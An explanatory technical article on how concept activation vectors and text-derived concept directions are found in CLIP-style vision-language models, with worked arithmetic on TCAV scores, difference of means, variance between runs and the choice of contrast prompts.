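# Finding concept directions in vision-language models without labelled examples

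## What is a concept direction, and why look for one without labelled examples?

An artificial neural network turns an image into a prediction through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, does arithmetic on it and passes on a new list. The list that a layer computes for a given input is that layer's *activation*. It often holds hundreds or thousands of numbers without names, so someone who wants to know whether the activation contains information about the stripes in a photograph cannot look up an entry called "stripes".

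A list of numbers is also a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. A *concept direction* is a vector in that space that researchers take to represent a concept. The more closely an activation lines up with it, the more strongly they take the concept to be present. Researchers usually find one from pictures that show the concept and pictures that don't. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, called a direction found this way a concept activation vector. Models such as CLIP place pictures and text in one space, so researchers can instead write the concept down and use the vector the model produces for that text.

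### Projection and cosine

As a simplified example, suppose each activation has only two numbers and the direction for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8). The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so this direction has length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. Suppose also that a photograph of a zebra produces the activation (4, 3), which has length 5.

The *dot product* of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries: 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. Because the concept direction has length one, this number is the *projection* of the activation onto it, the distance the activation reaches along that direction. Dividing the projection by the activation's length gives the *cosine* of the angle between the two vectors, 4.8 / 5 = 0.96. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

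A second photograph with the activation (8, 6) has a projection of 9.6, twice as large as the first, but the same cosine of 0.96. A plain wall with the activation (4, −3) has a projection and a cosine of zero. So the two measures can rank images differently when activations differ in length. They are equal when every vector has length one, and CLIP scales its final vector for each image or text, called an *embedding*, to that length. Scaling the zebra's vector to length one gives (0.8, 0.6), and its dot product with the direction is 0.96, the same as the cosine.

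### How CLIP learns from captions

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, the standard example of a *contrastive vision-language model*. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with accompanying text. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder whose outputs have the same number of dimensions.

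Training runs in batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. For each batch, the program computes the cosine of every image with every text, giving a table of about a billion entries, only 32,768 of which belong to true pairs. It multiplies all the cosines by a learned common factor, then applies a softmax to each image's row, exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total to get probabilities that sum to one. The loss for an image is large when its own text gets a low probability. The same calculation down the columns gives a loss for each text. Training reduces the average of the two losses, which raises the cosines of true pairs and lowers the others.

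Matching whole texts is an easier task than predicting their words. When Radford and colleagues replaced word prediction with matching in a simple baseline model, the model learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, about four times as efficiently.

This procedure doesn't refer to individual concepts, so the shared space represents "striped" only to the extent that it helps match pictures with texts. That is a reason to expect good directions for concepts people mention in captions and poor ones for concepts they leave out.

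### A classifier whose weights come from text

To classify a photograph with CLIP, one writes a prompt for each class, such as "A photo of a zebra." and "A photo of a horse.", and computes the embedding of each prompt. The image takes the class whose prompt has the highest cosine with it. Say the zebra prompt has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and the horse prompt (1, 0). The zebra photograph from before, (0.8, 0.6), has cosines of 0.96 and 0.80 with them, so the answer is "zebra". With the multiplier at the value where CLIP's training starts, about 14, the softmax turns these cosines into probabilities of roughly 91% and 9%. A larger multiplier would make the result look more certain without changing the order. (Real cosines are less tidy, partly because image and text embeddings sit in separate regions of the space, a separation known as the modality gap.)

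This is called *zero-shot classification* because, as *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) explains, the procedure uses no labelled instances of the candidate classes.

CLIP's procedure is also a linear classifier. A linear classifier gives each class *k* the score **w**ₖ · **x** + *b*ₖ, where **x** is the activation, **w**ₖ a vector of weights and *b*ₖ a constant, and picks the class with the highest score. Normally an algorithm fits the weights and constants to labelled images. CLIP instead uses the embedding of each class's prompt, such as the zebra prompt, as **w**ₖ and sets *b*ₖ to zero. Radford and colleagues make the same point when they describe the text encoder as a hypernetwork, meaning a network whose output serves as the weights of another model. The embedding of a class prompt is therefore already a concept direction, and an image's score is its projection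 onto that direction.

A classifier fitted to labelled images can be compared fairly with one made from text because both have the same form and can work on the same image embeddings, so any difference in accuracy comes from the weights. Over 20 datasets, Radford and colleagues found that the text-made classifier matched, on average, one fitted to four labelled images per class. On ImageNet it matched one fitted to 16 per class. The number of labelled images per class needed to match the text-made classifier varied widely across datasets, from less than one to an estimated 184, with a median of 5.4.

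When it was trained on all the labels in a dataset, though, the fitted classifier was usually 10 to 25 percentage points more accurate, so the same space contained better directions than the ones from text. The 2021 models were especially weak at counting objects and classifying satellite images, and were close to chance at judging the distance to the nearest car. On handwritten digits, CLIP reached 88% accuracy, lower than a simple classifier on the raw pixels.

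### Readable from the activation, or used by the model?

Projecting an activation onto a concept direction is a simple case of *probing*. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general method, which is to train a second, usually small, classifier to predict some property from a trained network's activations. If the classifier predicts the property well, the property can be read from the activations.

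A property can be readable from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it. For example, the activations of a network that sorts animals from vehicles might show whether a scene is indoors or outdoors, even though the later layers don't use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions that this can happen when information is left over from earlier processing. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that the property is absent, since the probe may be too simple for the way the network encodes it.

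Belinkov reviews experiments on whether language models use the properties that probes can read from their activations, and the results are mixed. Yanai Elazar and colleagues trained linear probes for properties such as parts of speech, then removed from the activations the information the probes relied on. Removing an easily read property did not necessarily reduce performance much. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's activations, and the model then did better on tests of subject-verb agreement. So models use some of the properties that probes can read, but you can't identify which ones from a probe's accuracy.

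More recent work on vision-language models shows that there can be a wide gap between what a model's activations encode and what it answers. These models join an image encoder to a language model and answer questions in sentences. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested them on simple questions about circles and crossing lines, which they often got wrong. Yet linear probes on the image encoders of two of the models solved two of these tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), Shahgir, Chen and colleagues had models pick the matching shape from four candidates. On irregular shapes without names, one small model answered correctly 29.0% of the time, barely above chance. Comparing activations at that model's best layer gave the right match 74.2% of the time.

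The gap depended on the concept. When Shahgir and colleagues asked about matching locations on photographed objects, a larger model's answers scored 13.7 points below what could be read from its activations for locations without a common name, but only 3.3 points below for nameable parts such as a bicycle pedal. Nameable concepts are the easier cases because text can supply a direction for them. Even for these, a high projection shows only that the concept can be read from the activations. To test whether the model uses it, one has to change something, such as the activation, and measure the effect on the output. Kim and colleagues, for example, measured how the score for "zebra" responds when the activation moves slightly along the direction for "striped".

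### What concept images cost

Collecting example pictures is hard when there are many concepts, or when only an expert can recognise them. In other cases it can be easy; Kim and colleagues, for example, ran some of their experiments with 30 images from a search engine.

In *LG-CAV*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) used Broden, a collection of 63,305 images annotated for 1,197 visual concepts. Most of the images show several concepts at once. The researchers kept only those that showed a single concept, which left 17,746 images and 468 concepts. They then trained ordinary concept activation vectors with ten positive and ten negative images each, to simulate a shortage of data. Averaged over all concepts, the vectors' accuracy was about 65% to 73%, depending on the network, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

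In medicine, each label takes an expert's time. In *TextCAVs*, Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) wanted to test a chest X-ray model against 5,000 sentences from radiology reports, which would have required 150,000 labelled examples at 30 images per sentence. Getting the directions from text avoids this labelling and also lets users try a new idea as soon as they think of it.

Example pictures also show more than the concept, a problem that spending more money doesn't fully solve. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a direction learned from photographs of chief executives, and pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because executives wear them. Words can single out one aspect of a picture, and Radford and colleagues think this is why a prompt could work as well as several labelled images. But CLIP learned from uncurated pictures and captions and picked up many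 social biases from them, so a direction for "chief executive" taken from text may well include the suit too. Radford and colleagues also concede that many visual concepts are hard to put into words.

### Three meanings of "without labels"

Researchers use the phrase for situations that differ in what they demand.

**A direction can be found without using any images.** Someone writes a description of the concept, and CLIP's text encoder turns it into a vector, which serves as the direction. Only this step is image-free, because the encoder itself was trained on 400 million captioned images. Whether captions count as labels is partly a matter of vocabulary. Radford and colleagues cite four earlier papers on learning from images paired with text, and each describes the approach differently: unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised.

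Often the network of interest, the *target model*, is not CLIP, and text cannot be embedded directly in its activation space. Unlabelled images can link the two models, because both can process them. Nicolson and colleagues passed a fifth of the ImageNet training images through CLIP and a target model, then fitted linear maps between the two sets of vectors without needing the class labels. After that, each new concept required only text. Huang and colleagues instead fit each direction separately, so that its cosines with 1,000 images approximate those CLIP gives for the concept's text description. Their method can work without labelled data, as they advertise, but their main accuracy figures come from a comparison in which they also trained on ten positive and ten negative labelled images per concept.

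Nicolson and colleagues used hand labels only to test their directions. They ranked their report sentences by how strongly each one's direction affected a diagnosis, then judged whether the top 50 had anything to do with that diagnosis.

A direction is *label-free* if no image labelled for the concept was used to produce it. Unlabelled images can still be used to find the direction, and labelled ones to test it afterwards. Labels can easily influence the method by accident. While developing CLIP, Radford and colleagues repeatedly checked results on full validation sets, often with thousands of labelled images, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for a true zero-shot setting. Someone who tries ten wordings of a prompt and keeps the one that scores best on labelled images is doing the same thing on a smaller scale.

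## How are concept directions found when labelled examples exist?

Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors as part of Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which has become the standard method.

### From example images to a TCAV score

Suppose someone wants to know whether an image classifier's "zebra" score depends on stripes. They collect a positive set, which consists of pictures of striped things, and a negative set, which in the standard version is just random photographs. The striped things needn't be zebras, and "striped" needn't be a class the network learned in training. They run both sets through the network as far as one chosen layer and record the activations. (In a convolutional network, a layer's output is a grid with several numbers at each position, so they flatten it into one long list.)

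Next they fit a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. With only two groups, a single score **w** · **a** + *b* is enough, positive on one side of a flat boundary and negative on the other. The weight vector **w** is the boundary's *normal*, meaning it is at right angles to the boundary, and it points towards the side with the striped pictures. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is **w** scaled to length one.

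This classifier is also a probe. From its accuracy on held-out images, Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to separate throughout a network, whereas objects and people became easier in later layers. (The directions found at different layers need not agree.)

The rest of the network turns the activation into a score for "zebra". The gradient of that score lists how fast it changes as each number in the activation changes. The dot product of the gradient with the CAV is the *directional derivative*, the rate at which the score changes when the activation moves along the concept direction:

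*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(**a**) · **v**

Here *h* is the zebra score as a function of the activation **a** of image *x*, and **v** is the CAV. If **v** is the direction (0.6, 0.8) for "striped" from the earlier example, and the gradient of *h* at the zebra photograph's activation is (2, −1), then *S* = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. Moving the activation by 0.1 along **v** therefore raises the zebra score by about 0.04.

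The *TCAV score* is the share of a class's images for which *S* is positive. If *S* is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. Only the sign counts, so an image with *S* = 0.0004 adds as much as one with *S* = 0.4. A TCAV score of 0.8 therefore means that moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 80% of the photographs, but each rise could be tiny.

A classifier fitted to any two sets of images has a normal vector that can be taken as a direction, even if both sets are random. To guard against meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with new random images, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras, and this test eliminated it.

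Other researchers measure the chance level instead of assuming it is 0.5. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) compares each concept's scores from 20 runs with scores from 20 runs in which a random set replaced the concept images. Both tests account for luck in drawing the random images, but they don't help if the concept images share some other feature. If every striped picture shows fabric, the method can find a direction for "fabric" just as consistently as one for "stripes".

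Kim and colleagues also checked the scores against a roughly known answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written in each picture, and varied how often the word was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without words to see whether each relied on the picture or the word. All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, but they differed in how much they relied on it for cucumbers. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "word" followed the same pattern. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, though a cab and a printed word are much easier to tell apart than most pairs of concepts.

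### Three ways to compute the vector

**The normal of a classifier.** These methods fit a linear classifier and use the vector **w** normal to its boundary as the CAV. The original TCAV code defaults to a linear support vector machine (SVM), which maximizes the margin between the two sets (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026, *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*). Logistic regression, another common choice, models the probability that an image shows the concept as 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **a** + *b*)) and picks the **w** and *b* that make the observed labels most likely. Ridge regression predicts the labels, written as +1 and −1, by least squares, with a penalty λ on the squared length of **w**.

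**The difference of means.** This method needs no classifier. One averages the activations of the positive set, averages those of the negative set and subtracts:

**v** = **μ**₊ − **μ**₋

**The pattern-CAV.** Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, turn the regression around. A classifier predicts the label from the activation, but they predict the activation from the label *t*, using the model **a** ≈ *t***v** + **b**. Least squares gives

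**v** = cov(**a**, *t*) / var(*t*)

where the covariance is computed separately for each number in the activation. If *t* is 1 for images with the concept and 0 for the rest, the best prediction for each group is simply its average activation. So **v**, the change in the prediction when *t* goes from 0 to 1, is again **μ**₊ − **μ**₋. The general formula would also accept graded labels, such as 0.3 for a faintly striped shirt.

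FastCAV, a more recent method, subtracts the average of all the images from the average of the positive ones, which gives a shorter vector than the difference of means but in the same direction. The difference of means, the pattern-CAV and FastCAV are all the same vector when computed from the same images and scaled to length one, although *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for concept directions in image models, lists them as separate methods.

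So there are really two kinds of answer, one from separating the sets and one from subtracting their averages.

### An example where the two disagree

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first rises with both stripes and brightness, while the second rises with brightness only. The average activation is (0, 0) for random images and (1, 0) for striped ones, so stripes shift the mean by (1, 0). Within each group, both numbers have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8 because both depend on brightness.

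The difference of means is (1, 0). To find the best linear classifier, consider scores of the form *a*₁ + *c a*₂, where *c* is the weight on the second number. The average score of striped images is 1 higher than that of random ones whatever *c* is, because the two groups have the same average on the second number. But *c* does affect how much the scores vary within each group. Their variance is

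1 + 2 × 0.8*c* + *c*²

which is smallest at *c* = −0.8, where it equals 0.36. With normally distributed activations, this gives the best linear classifier, so its weights point along (1, −0.8). The angle between that and (1, 0) is about 39 degrees.

The second number alone can't be used to tell whether an image has stripes, but subtracting 0.8 times it from the first removes much of the variation that brightness causes in the first. A random striped image scores higher than a random image without stripes about 76% of the time with the direction (1, 0), and about 88% of the time with (1, −0.8). This percentage is called the AUC. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the same geometry in language models, where two sets of activations can overlap considerably along the line between their means and still be fairly easy for a linear classifier to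 separate.

So (1, −0.8) is the better direction for detecting stripes. But adding stripes to a picture changes its activation by (1, 0) on average, whereas moving along (1, −0.8) also shifts the activation towards that of a darker picture. Suppose the class score rises in step with the second number and doesn't depend on the first, so its gradient is (0, 1) for every image. Stripes then have no effect on the score, and the directional derivative along (1, 0) is correctly zero. Along (1, −0.8) the derivative is negative for every image, which gives a TCAV score of 0 and wrongly suggests that stripes consistently lower the class score.

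Units also affect the direction that logistic regression finds. If the first number were ten times as large in every image, the difference of means would be (10, 0), which still points the same way. In an unpenalised logistic regression, the weight on that number would shrink to a tenth, giving (0.1, −0.8), about 83 degrees from the actual shift. Pahde and colleagues prove that this inverse scaling holds in general. Rescaling the activations before fitting can reduce the problem, but they say that people commonly skip this step.

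A penalty on the weights moves the classifier's direction towards the difference of means. In the original example, ridge regression gives the direction (1, −0.8 / (1 + λ)), with λ measured on the scale of the variances. This direction is about 22 degrees from the difference of means at λ = 1 and 5 degrees at λ = 9. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept Activation Vectors* that with sets of equal size and a strong enough penalty, ridge regression gives approximately the difference of means in any number of dimensions. So two researchers who both report "a linear classifier's CAV" may have quite different vectors if they chose different penalties.

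### Does this happen in real networks?

Checking a concept direction requires knowing the true one, which nobody knows for ordinary photographs. Pahde and colleagues therefore used images to which they could add the concept themselves. They put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a collection of skin images and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. They also generated pictures of cartoon-like birds in which a single body part, such as the beak or wing, defined each class. For each image, they took the difference between the activations with and without the concept as the true direction.

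In all three datasets and all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, the pattern-CAV had a higher average cosine with the true directions than the SVM's normal did. The SVM was better at separating images with the concept from images without it, which is the same trade-off as in the example.

The comparison of cosines somewhat favours the pattern-CAV, because the average of all the with-minus-without differences is itself a difference of means, which is what the pattern-CAV computes. The effects on TCAV scores are more informative. Each bird class depended on one part and the other parts were random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part, and that part's TCAV score should have been far from 0.5. The pattern-CAV gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks tested. The classifier methods gave scores closer to 0.5 in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, and the SVM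 direction even gave the wrong sign for some "wing" images. In ResNet18, every method got a perfect score.

Pahde and colleagues then used the directions to train networks to stop relying on the timestamps. They penalised the network when its output was sensitive to movement along the timestamp direction. To measure success, they used an attribution method, which estimates how much each part of an image contributes to the output. In VGG16, the timestamp's share of the total was 62% before the correction. It fell to 26% with the pattern-CAV, but only to between 54% and 60% with the four classifier methods. In ResNet18, the share started at 30%, and no method reduced it below 28%.

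They recommend classifier weights for detecting a concept and the pattern-CAV for measuring or changing what a network does with it. Zaigrajew and colleagues' results on the final embeddings of CLIP and two other image models fit this fairly well. The SVM separated concepts best, but removing its direction from the embeddings also changed how well a classifier using them performed on images without the concept.

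The difference of means also has a weakness, which is that it includes every average difference between the two sets. If the striped images in the example had been brighter on average than the others, the difference of means would have pointed partly towards brightness. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) computed pattern-CAVs from photographs of celebrities and got similar directions for "beard" and "necktie", which often occur together in pictures of men. A classifier can also use such correlated features to separate the two sets, so switching to one doesn't solve the problem.

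### How much does the vector change between runs?

Because the negative images are a random sample, a second sample gives a different CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau measured how much CAVs vary between samples. They kept the concept images fixed, varied the number *N* of random images from 10 to 300, and computed 50 CAVs at each size. The total variance, summed over all the numbers in the vector, fell roughly as 1/*N*. They found this pattern for classifier normals and for differences of means, in networks for images, text and tables, and in the image encoders of CLIP and LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures.

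A CAV computed as a difference of means varies less when more random images are used, because the variance of an average of *N* independent samples is 1/*N* times that of a single sample. In the two-dimensional example, the second number of the CAV should be 0, but with 50 random images it has a standard deviation of 0.14. This typically tilts the vector by about 8 degrees, compared with about 4 degrees for 200 random images. In a real layer, the CAV has hundreds or thousands of numbers, each with its own error, so the total tilt can be much larger.

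More random images can't correct for having few concept images, however. The formula that Schnoor and colleagues derive for the covariance of the difference of means has one term for each set:

Cov(**v**) = **Σ**₋ / *n*₋ + **Σ**₊ / *n*₊

where **Σ** is the covariance of the activations within a set and *n* is the number of images in it. With 30 striped images in the example, the second term alone produces a typical tilt of about 10 degrees, even with a million random photographs. Wenkmann and Garreau don't count this error, because they treat the concept images as given. Their 1/*N* describes how quickly the vector settles on the direction for those particular images, which may not be the direction for stripes in general.

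The TCAV score can be unstable even when the CAV is stable. If the class score for an image barely depends on the concept, the directional derivative is close to zero, and a small change in the CAV can flip its sign. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling as *N* grew. They recommend splitting the random images into several sets, computing a CAV and a score from each, and averaging the scores.

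Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, question this advice because splitting the images leaves fewer for each CAV and makes it noisier. They propose keeping the images together and replacing the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, so that an image with a derivative near zero counts as about half. They prove that, if the scores are normally distributed, a suitable curve gives the same average result as splitting, with no more variance and only one CAV to compute. The dispute doesn't matter to someone who only needs the direction, because one CAV from all the images has the least variance. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means for that purpose, partly because it takes little computation.

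### What is the concept being compared with?

The random images influence the direction as much as the concept images do, because **μ**₋ is one of the two terms in **μ**₊ − **μ**₋.

Suppose most of the random photographs in the example happen to show night scenes. Their low brightness reduces both numbers, so their average activation is (−0.8, −1) instead of (0, 0). The same striped images now give a difference of means of (1.8, 1), about 29 degrees from the earlier direction. This new direction partly represents "taken in daylight". Collecting more night photographs would make it more stable but would not make it represent stripes any better.

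Schnoor and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have largely overlooked this dependence and that the choice of non-concept images is rather arbitrary. They manipulated a CAV for a ResNet-18 network to push the directional derivatives for three classes towards signs they had picked in advance. This shifted the derivatives and, with them, the TCAV scores. The test was a deliberate worst case, carried out directly on the activations, and doesn't show how much an honest choice between two photo collections would change the results. But a TCAV score is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports what the negative images were.

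Sometimes researchers choose the negative examples deliberately. Kim and colleagues define a *relative CAV*, which separates one concept from related ones. For "striped" textures, for example, the negative set can consist of dotted and meshed ones. The resulting direction leaves out much of what all three have in common, such as being a repeating pattern, so it captures a narrower distinction than a comparison with random photographs would. *ConEx* (2026), a method for showing which parts of an image matter to a classifier, also takes its negative examples from other concepts. *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026) uses relative CAVs to rank landscape features, such as roads, by their influence on predictions of where species live.

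Examples of a concept can be compared with examples of its opposite or with examples that merely lack it. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried both in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, using conceptors, which represent a concept by a graded collection of directions instead of a single one. When they amplified the concepts in a network, conceptors fitted to two opposites strengthened the evidence for both opposites more consistently than conceptors fitted to presence and absence. This may not carry over fully to single vectors, but it is a reason not to treat "not hot" and "cold" as interchangeable.

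When no negative examples are available, *From Concepts to Components* (2025) sets **μ**₋ to zero, so the direction is the average of the positive activations. This works badly if all activations share a large common part. Suppose random images average (10, 10) and striped ones average (11, 10). Subtracting the averages gives (1, 0), but the striped average alone points about 42 degrees away from that and has a cosine of 0.999 with the random average, so it reflects almost entirely what images have in common in this network.

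A label-free method faces the same problem. In the standard version of TCAV, only the positive set needs labels, because the negative set consists of random photographs. A written description such as "a striped pattern" is an obvious substitute for the positive set. But the embedding of that description also contains whatever it has in common with other descriptions, just as the average of the striped images contains what they have in common with other images. The researcher therefore has to replace the random photographs too, either with a second description or with an average over many unrelated ones, and the direction will depend on this choice.

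## How does a text prompt become a concept direction in a contrastive model?

The embedding of a prompt such as "a photo of a striped object" can be used directly as a concept direction, but it reflects the whole sentence, including "photo" and "object". The three main ways to isolate the concept are to average the embeddings of many prompts, to subtract the embedding of a contrasting prompt, and to fit a linear classifier to texts with and without the concept.

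### Averaging over templates

A *template* is a sentence with a gap for the concept's name, such as "a photo of a {}". To average over templates, one puts the name into each of *n* templates, embeds the resulting prompts, scales each embedding to length one and takes the mean. The mean is shorter than one unless all the embeddings agree, so one scales it again. *Concept-Constrained Prompt Learning for Few-Shot CLIP Adaptation* (2026) writes this as two formulas, which in the notation used here are

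**m** = (**t**₁ + … + **t**ₙ) / *n*

**v** = **m** / ‖**m**‖

where **t**₁ to **t**ₙ are the scaled embeddings and ‖**m**‖ is the length of **m**.

Suppose "a big striped object" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and "a small striped object" has (0.8, −0.6). Their mean is (0.8, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to unit length. Averaging cancels the second number, which reflected size, and keeps the first, which reflects what the prompts share. In a real embedding, the shared part includes stripes but also whatever "object" contributes, because the word is in both prompts.

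The dot product of an image with **m** equals the average of its dot products with the separate prompts, so ranking images by their mean score over all the templates takes only one dot product per image.

Radford and colleagues used 80 templates on ImageNet, which raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over the single prompt "A photo of a {label}." The gain was smaller for SigLIP 2, a contrastive model from 2025, which Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) tested in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*. SigLIP 2 reached 83.4% with the class name alone, 84.5% with the best single template and 85.0% with the average of seven. One of the seven described an origami version of the class and scored only 79.9% by itself, but they found that even templates like this improved the average's accuracy. Averaging the prompts worked better than keeping them separate and choosing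 the class of the nearest one.

The prompts can also be complete captions. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) write a set of captions for each concept, average their embeddings and use the average to explain the predictions of other image classifiers.

### Subtracting a second prompt

Averaging can't remove something that every prompt contains, but subtraction can. Kim, Oh and colleagues, in *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, embed a prompt that names the concept and a neutral one, "A photo of object", and take the difference. With **t**₊ for the embedding of the concept prompt and **t**₀ for that of the contrast prompt, this *prompt-difference direction* is

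**v** = (**t**₊ − **t**₀) / ‖**t**₊ − **t**₀‖

The concept prompt is "A photo of {} object" for colours and textures, "A photo of object made of {}" for materials, and "A photo of object on {}" for scenes. The two prompts should differ only in the concept, so that "photo" and "object" largely cancel.

The projection onto this direction has a simple meaning. For an image embedding **x**,

**x** · (**t**₊ − **t**₀) = **x** · **t**₊ − **x** · **t**₀

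The right-hand side is the image's score for the concept prompt minus its score for the contrast prompt. A zero-shot classifier with only these two prompts assigns the image to the concept when this value is positive. The classifier's boundary, where the value is zero, is a flat surface perpendicular to **t**₊ − **t**₀. The unscaled difference is therefore the normal to this boundary, just as a CAV is the normal to the boundary of a classifier fitted to images.

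The probabilities match too. With two classes, CLIP's softmax gives the concept the probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(**x** · **t**₊ − **x** · **t**₀)))

where *s* is the common factor that multiplies all the cosines. This is the formula for logistic regression with the weights **w** = *s*(**t**₊ − **t**₀) and *b* = 0. In the earlier example, the zebra prompt was (0.6, 0.8), the horse prompt (1, 0) and the zebra photograph (0.8, 0.6). The difference between the prompts is (−0.4, 0.8), and its dot product with the photograph is 0.16, which is indeed 0.96 − 0.80. With *s* at about 14, the formula gives the same 91% as before.

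Scaling the difference to length one divides every image's score by the same positive number, so the order of the images and the boundary stay the same. That number is the length of the difference, which varies between concepts. If the two prompts have cosine *c*, the length is √(2 − 2*c*), which is 0.75 for *c* = 0.72 and 0.51 for *c* = 0.87. Scaling therefore enlarges scores more when the prompts are more similar.

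### Fitting a classifier to texts

Instead of one prompt on each side, one can write or generate many texts that mention the concept and many that don't. One embeds them all, labels them *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, and fits a linear classifier. With logistic regression, this means choosing the **w** and *b* that minimise the sum over all texts of

log(1 + e^(−*y*(**w** · **t** + *b*)))

usually with a penalty on the length of **w**. As with a CAV, the direction is **w** scaled to length one. To score an image, one simply puts its embedding **x** in the place of **t**. The labels describe sentences and come free with them, so the direction is still label-free in the sense used here.

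With one text on each side, **w** points along **t**₊ − **t**₀, so a prompt difference is the simplest case of this method. With more texts, the classifier's normal and the difference between the two averages can point in different directions, for the same reasons as with images.

Mirza, Karlinsky and colleagues (2023), in *TAP*, use the method with many classes at once. They ask a language model to describe each class, embed the descriptions with CLIP, add random noise to the embeddings and train a classifier to predict the class name from them. Then they apply the classifier to image embeddings. Its accuracy averaged 58.9% over eight datasets, compared with 52.8% for CLIP's own classifier with a single template and 55.8% with a set of templates chosen for each dataset.

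Most of that gain seems to come from the descriptions. When Mirza and colleagues trained a classifier on CLIP's template prompts instead, accuracy was 54.3%, slightly worse than using those prompts directly. This comparison didn't include an average of their new descriptions, so we can't tell from it whether fitting a classifier was better than averaging. The modality gap is another reason for caution, since the classifier is fitted to texts but applied to images.

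### Three contrasts for "striped"

Prompt differences and text classifiers both need texts without the concept, and the choice of texts changes what the direction measures. For stripes, a researcher might subtract "an object", "a plain object" or "an object that is not striped".

As a simplified example, suppose embeddings have three numbers and, to keep the arithmetic short, nobody scales them to length one. The first number is positive for patterned things and negative for plain ones. The second is positive for stripes and negative for spots. The third is positive for texts that contain the word "not". The embeddings of the prompts are then:

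- "a striped object": (1, 1, 0)
- "an object": (0, 0, 0)
- "a plain object": (−1, 0, 0)
- "an object that is not striped": (0.9, 0.9, 0.7)

The last one assumes that adding "not" hardly changes the first two numbers. The table shows how three images project onto each prompt-difference direction: a striped shirt at (1, 1, 0), a spotted dress at (1, −1, 0) and a white wall at (−1, 0, 0).

| Subtracted prompt | Difference before scaling | Striped shirt | Spotted dress | White wall |
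|---|---|---|---|---|
| "an object" | (1, 1, 0) | 1.41 | 0 | −0.71 |
| "a plain object" | (2, 1, 0) | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.89 |
| "an object that is not striped" | (0.1, 0.1, −0.7) | 0.28 | 0 | −0.14 |

**Subtracting the neutral prompt** gives a direction for whatever "striped" adds to "object". Part of this is general patternedness, so the dress scores higher than the wall. This contrast is available for every concept, but the neutral prompt may have associations of its own. If captions with the word "object" mostly accompany product photographs, subtracting it also pushes the direction away from product photographs.

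**The opposite** gives a scale from plain to striped. The spotted dress gets a positive score because it is closer to striped than to plain, although it has no stripes. This scale works for sorting a catalogue in which every shirt is either plain or striped, but it is misleading for finding stripes among all kinds of patterns. "A spotted object" would be a better contrast for that purpose, because the difference would be (0, 2, 0) and only the kind of pattern would affect the score.

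**The negated prompt** gives a direction in the example that consists almost entirely of the third number, which has nothing to do with stripes. The prompt looks like the best choice because the researcher wants to measure presence against absence, and it does rank the images correctly, but the scores are small. If the white wall's third number were −0.5, the wall would score 0.35 and outrank the shirt.

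### Why "not striped" is a weak contrast

In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) measured how far CLIP places words and phrases from their opposites and negations. They describe images as weighted sums of word vectors and wanted to see whether a negative weight would mean anything. They took 71 pairs of antonyms from MIT States, a dataset of objects in different states. They also put "not" in front of every entry in their vocabulary of common words and two-word phrases from captions. They then computed the average cosine between the members of each pair, before and after subtracting the average embedding of the vocabulary (centring).

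| Pair | Mean cosine before centring | Mean cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and antonym | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Concept and "not" plus the concept | 0.87 | 0.61 |

After centring, CLIP's vectors for antonyms are about 82 degrees apart, which is close to a right angle, so "night" isn't simply the negative of "day". A concept and its negation are still only about 52 degrees apart. Bhalla and colleagues point out that they are more similar than the average photograph and its own caption.

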